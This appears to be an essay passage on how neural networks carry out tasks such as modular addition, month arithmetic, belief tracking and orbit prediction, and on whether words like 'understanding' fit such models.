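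The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers, which lies inside the circle, and finds which slice it falls in. On an ordinary clock face, 6 + 7 and 10 + 3 both make 1. The midpoint of 6 and 7 is near the rim, halfway between those two hours. The midpoint of 10 and 3 is near the centre, on the opposite side. The midpoints of all pairs that make 1 lie on the same line through the centre, so the network only has to identify that line to find the answer.

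This fails when the numbers are opposite each other. On the clock face, 1 + 7 makes 8 and 2 + 8 makes 10, but both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, where all the lines cross. No two of 59 numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close enough to cause errors. Here too, using several circles can reduce the errors. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a pizza network to one circle, it got 32.8 percent of the sums right. With three circles it got 91.4 percent right, while a clock network with three circles got them all right.

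The clock algorithm requires multiplying the inputs, which attention can do, while the pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which feed-forward layers compute easily. As Zhong and colleagues reduced the influence of attention, networks switched from the clock algorithm to the pizza algorithm. Zhong and colleagues suspected that some networks combined the two. Many networks used neither algorithm, and only about a third of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles at all.

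*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that clock and pizza, which look like different algorithms for the same job, are two versions of a single algorithm based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder means the number must be 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second means it must be 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists. Each circle in a network similarly narrows down the answer, though only approximately, and the right answer is the one that all the circles favour. McCracken and colleagues compare this to a standard way of searching a graph, which programmers regard as one algorithm even though they can store the list of places to visit in different ways.

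In a later paper, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) draw the stronger conclusion that the clock algorithm is possible but doesn't arise naturally. They downloaded a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained, and found the pizza's disc of midpoints in the first layer of both. They also proved that the clock's ring of points can't occur there under certain conditions, which held in nearly all the networks they trained.

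McCracken and colleagues' argument concerns the level of description, so someone can accept it and still say that clock and pizza differ when described in more detail. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues dispute whether both algorithms were there at all. If one wasn't, the pair is not an example of multiple realization at any level of description. The networks' outputs did differ, however, because the pizza network's confidence in the right answer depended much more on how far apart the two inputs were.

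A method can also look strange because researchers are describing it in the wrong terms. Networks that multiply modulo a prime number seemed to use a messier algorithm than those that add, with every frequency involved. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the algorithm looked messy because it had been analyzed with a mathematical tool suited to addition. Analysis with a tool suited to multiplication shows that the network multiplies by adding exponents, as a slide rule does. For example, modulo 7, 2 equals 3² and 6 equals 3³. Adding the exponents gives 3⁵, which equals 5 modulo 7, as does 2 × 6 = 12.

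### Six months after August

People who require a human-like mechanism might expect a more familiar method to be better. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) offers a comparison by examining how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model represents the months in a circle, so it could have added as on a twelve-hour clock, starting again after twelve. Instead, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February, as a person might.

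The evidence comes from interchange interventions. When the researchers copied part of the model's state from "six months after August" into an ordinary addition problem, they expected the model to answer 14. Interventions of this kind produced the expected number in over 60 percent of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, and never produced a month. Copying in the other direction, from 6 + 8 into a question about months, tended to produce February.

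The same 28 neurons in one layer contribute to the sums for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. Disabling them cut the model's accuracy on plain addition from 95 to 24 percent. These neurons again work on circles, now with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, rather than carrying digits. So Llama's method for working out the month is much like a person's when described as two steps, but Llama carries out the first step quite differently.

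Llama used the more human-like method but was less reliable than the small network, though it also had to understand a question in English. It got 82 percent of the questions about months right (counting only those that asked for at most twelve months ahead), and most of its mistakes came when the answer passed the end of the year. In many of the questions it got wrong, it computed the right total but failed to turn it into a month.

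Llama's advantage is that it uses one mechanism for several kinds of problem. Sharing a mechanism requires more than similar internal representations. *Artificial Unintelligence?* (2026) examines circuits that represent the material for different tasks in similar circles, and argues that a mismatch between the circuits' operations limits how far one can use what another has computed.

### Beer, coffee and tea

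Tracking beliefs is harder to define than addition, where everyone agrees which function the system has to compute. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) examines how three language models answer questions about very short stories. In one story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model has to say what Bob or Carla believes is in one of the containers. If Bob couldn't see what Carla was doing, the right answer to what he believes is in the cup is "unknown".

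Suppose the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. Prakash and colleagues propose that the model finds the answer in three steps:

- While reading the story, it marks each person, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. At the word "coffee", it stores the markers for the second person and second container together with the marker for the second drink.
- At the end of the question, it has the markers for Carla and the cup. It looks back for the place where it stored this pair, and retrieves "second drink".
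- It looks back again for the drink with that marker, and retrieves "coffee".

The researchers call each of these retrievals a lookback. When the story says that Bob can observe Carla, the model also forms a marker for that relation. Another lookback uses that marker to add information about Carla's actions to what the model has stored about Bob.

To test the last two steps, they paired this kind of story with another that reversed the order of the people and containers and used new drinks. The right answer to the other story was "tea", its first drink. They copied the model's state at the end of that prompt into its run on the original. If the state already held the word, the model should answer "tea". If it held only the marker for the first drink, the model should answer "beer", which is the first drink in the original story and the wrong answer for both.

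In Llama-3-70B, copying the state at any layer from 34 to 52 consistently produced "beer", and copying it after layer 56 produced "tea" in all 80 cases. The answer "beer" is hard to explain unless the model uses a marker that is independent of the particular drinks. This is good evidence of variable binding, which the structure view requires. The mechanism resembles those that link Ann to pie, and it would presumably work just as well for a question about who filled which cup.

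The mechanism may therefore have little to do with beliefs. A record of who did what is enough to answer every question correctly when nobody can see anyone else, but the model also needs a record of who saw what when some people can see others. The prompt also included an instruction to answer "unknown" about people who were unaware of something, so the link between not seeing and not knowing came partly from the instructions.

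Nobody in these stories has a false belief, either, because the contents never change after someone has seen them. In the classic test for children, Sally puts an object away and Anne moves it while Sally is out, so Sally's belief about where it is becomes false. Prakash and colleagues report that the mechanism also appears in BigToM, another set of stories about beliefs. But a record of who saw what can also represent Sally's false belief, as long as it keeps her old information when Anne moves the object.

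Other stories would separate the two capacities better. Carla might lie to Bob about the cup, or Bob might trust a wrong label on the bottle. He would then believe something that he never saw and that was never true. A system that attributes beliefs should also be able to combine Bob's belief with what he wants, and predict that he will reach for the bottle if he wants coffee and thinks it is in there. This ability also matters on the integration view, but these experiments don't test it.

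Theory of mind isn't defined sharply enough in humans to settle whether an unfamiliar algorithm has it. Prakash and colleagues describe it as the ability to infer other people's mental states, but this doesn't specify how many kinds of mental state a system must be able to infer, or how many ways of acquiring them it must handle. Psychologists have argued for decades about whether chimpanzees attribute beliefs or only keep track of what others have seen. When a story is this simple, people may often only keep track of what others have seen, too. We also can't say whether lookbacks resemble the human method, because nobody knows that method in comparable detail.

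In Marr's terms, the disagreement about beliefs is at the computational level, because tracking who saw what and attributing beliefs are different functions that give the same answers to these stories. Learning more about the algorithm helps only after we decide which function we mean. We can then use what we learn to choose new stories to try.

### Kepler without Newton

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, studied a transformer whose performance suggested much more ability than it had. They trained it on simulated planetary orbits, and it learned to predict the planets' positions accurately, even in solar systems that were not in its training data.

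In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits very well. He knew that each planet follows an ellipse, but not why. Isaac Newton later explained this with a force that is proportional to both masses and falls with the square of the distance between them:

F = G · m₁m₂ / r²

The same law can be used to solve many other problems. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether the model had found something like it.

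The researchers trained the model further on a small set of examples in which the correct output was the force on a planet at each point of its path. If the model already organised its predictions around something like Newton's law, it should need only a few examples to predict other forces correctly. Its predictions were poor. The researchers then searched for the formula that best described the predicted forces. Across many solar systems, the formulas looked nothing like Newton's law, and they changed depending on which part of the data the researchers used. The model behaved as if it had a collection of heuristics, each suited to a particular task.

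Vafa and colleagues used the same approach on networks trained on Othello. They gave a network small invented tasks in which the right output depended only on the state of the board, and looked at how it applied what it had learned to new games. The networks tended to treat two boards alike if they allowed the same legal moves, even when the discs were in different places. So a network may represent the whole board, as earlier experiments suggested, and still not rely on that representation when learning a new task.

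In Marr's terms, the orbit model computes later positions from earlier ones, which several algorithms can do, some without using forces. On the performance view, the model can predict orbits but can't calculate forces. Someone who holds the structure or role view would look for one rule that covers every planet, and the force experiment showed no sign of one. The model's method may be closer to Kepler's than to Newton's, but both are human methods, so requiring a human-like mechanism does little to settle the question. On the integration view, the model can't use whatever it uses to predict positions to work out forces.

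This doesn't rule out something like a force inside the model. Vafa and colleagues chose to test how the model adapts rather than examine its mechanism, so the model might hold the relevant information in a form that the extra training failed to use. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that the reason for the failure was unclear, and argues that a transformer's inductive biases, its built-in preferences for some solutions over others, guide which kind of world model it learns. If so, a network with different biases might learn Newton's law from the same data.

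Another study by Vafa and colleagues shows why this caution is worthwhile. In 2024, they trained a transformer on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. It nearly always made legal turns, but it did badly when they forced it to take detours, and they concluded that it was very far from having the true street map. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, report that they and a colleague later recovered an accurate map from the model's internal states. On detours, the model's representation of its own position on the map was too weak, and noise sometimes made it continue from the wrong junction. Nobody has yet shown anything similar for the orbit model.

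### Range, change and transfer

Of these systems, the orbit model handled the most varied inputs and the small adding network the least varied. Correct answers on many new cases therefore don't separate the successes from the failure, and more evidence of the same kind would have made the orbit model look even better.

Changing something about a model is more informative. After the researchers changed one marker, Llama answered "beer", as their account of the mechanism predicted. Removing a frequency from the adding network impaired it in the way its algorithm implies. Vafa and colleagues retrained the orbit model on a new task, and its answers followed no single law. That is a different kind of test, because the other studies altered internal states or outputs without retraining. A fairer comparison would look for a representation of force inside the orbit model and alter it.

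The orbit model most clearly failed the test of transfer to related tasks, but how much this matters depends on the capacity. Saying that a model understands gravity implies something about how it handles forces, while saying that it can predict orbits does not. The adding network's inability to add modulo 114 counts against saying that it can add, but its inability to multiply doesn't. For belief tracking, the relevant transfer would be to lies, wrong labels and predictions of what people will do.

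The strangeness of the algorithm had little effect on the verdict in any of these cases. This supports Millière and Rathkopf's complaint about mechanistic chauvinism, at least for capacities we can define by the answers they should produce. Anyone who still thinks that "reasoning" names a human process would have to say how closely another process must match it, and the months case shows that a single model can match it at one level of detail but not at another.

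### Refuse, extend or split

When it is unclear whether a model has a cognitive capacity, one option is to avoid psychological terms and say only that the model multiplies matrices or matches patterns.

Queloz and Beckmann argue that this doesn't work as a general policy. A doctor who gets an unusual diagnosis from a model has to decide whether to trust it, so she needs to know whether the model picked up on superficial associations or on how causes, symptoms and treatments are connected. Knowing that it multiplied matrices doesn't help her, because it does that whether the diagnosis is brilliant or absurd. If she describes a model that picked up on the connections as doing "structure-tracking pattern-matching", she has brought back the concept of understanding under another name.

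This is a good argument against giving up all psychological words, but it doesn't show that we need any particular one. When a more modest description covers everything we have evidence for, we lose nothing by using it. For example, we can say that the orbit model predicts orbits without adding that it knows physics.

Another option is to extend the word's meaning. Until the middle of the twentieth century, a computer was usually a person who did calculations for a living. When people began to use the word for machines, they still expected a computer to calculate correctly, but no longer expected it to have human needs such as rest.

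Queloz and Beckmann propose to revise "understanding" in a similar way, by deciding which inferences from the word to keep, add and drop. They keep the inference from understanding to trust. They add a connection to a model's internal organisation, so that a model understands what it is doing when its answer comes from what they call sound circuitry. Sound circuitry must reflect the relevant structure of the subject, be applied correctly and control the answer. It can consist of several mechanisms, which can differ from one occasion to another.

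"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" drops the assumption that someone who can explain a task can also do it. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained that the first and third lines of an ABAB poem must rhyme. It then completed a poem by ending the third line with "soft", although the first line ended with "out". When asked, it correctly said that these words don't rhyme. A person who did this would baffle us, but in a model the parts that explain a rule may be separate from the parts that follow it.

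The definition also separates how good a model's mechanism is from how reliably it controls the answers, which would help with the taxi model, whose map was better than its navigation. But a pocket calculator would meet this definition, as it did the one for principled understanding. Queloz and Beckmann can accept this if the word "understanding" is only meant to guide trust within a stated range of cases. However, most people who hear that a model understands something will still make the inferences that philosophers have dropped, including that a model that can explain how to do something can also do it.

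Splitting the concept avoids some of this, as psychologists have found with memory. Some people with amnesia get better at a skill with practice but can't remember having practised, so asking whether they have a good memory isn't much use without saying which kind. It seems we could split belief tracking in the same way. We could say that Llama keeps track of who has access to which facts, at least in simple stories, and leave open whether it attributes beliefs that come from lies and mistakes. Millière and Rathkopf expect research on language models to produce "a novel ontology of cognitive kinds", which would presumably contain many such distinctions.

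Splitting can also go too far. If every model gets its own capacity, we can't learn anything about one model by studying another, which is the same problem we had with jade. A split is more useful if it also applies elsewhere, as this one might to chimpanzees and very young children. It should also mark a difference that affects what we can expect. Addition by clock and addition by pizza probably don't need separate names for most purposes, but someone who wants to know which sums a damaged network will get wrong has a good reason to distinguish them.
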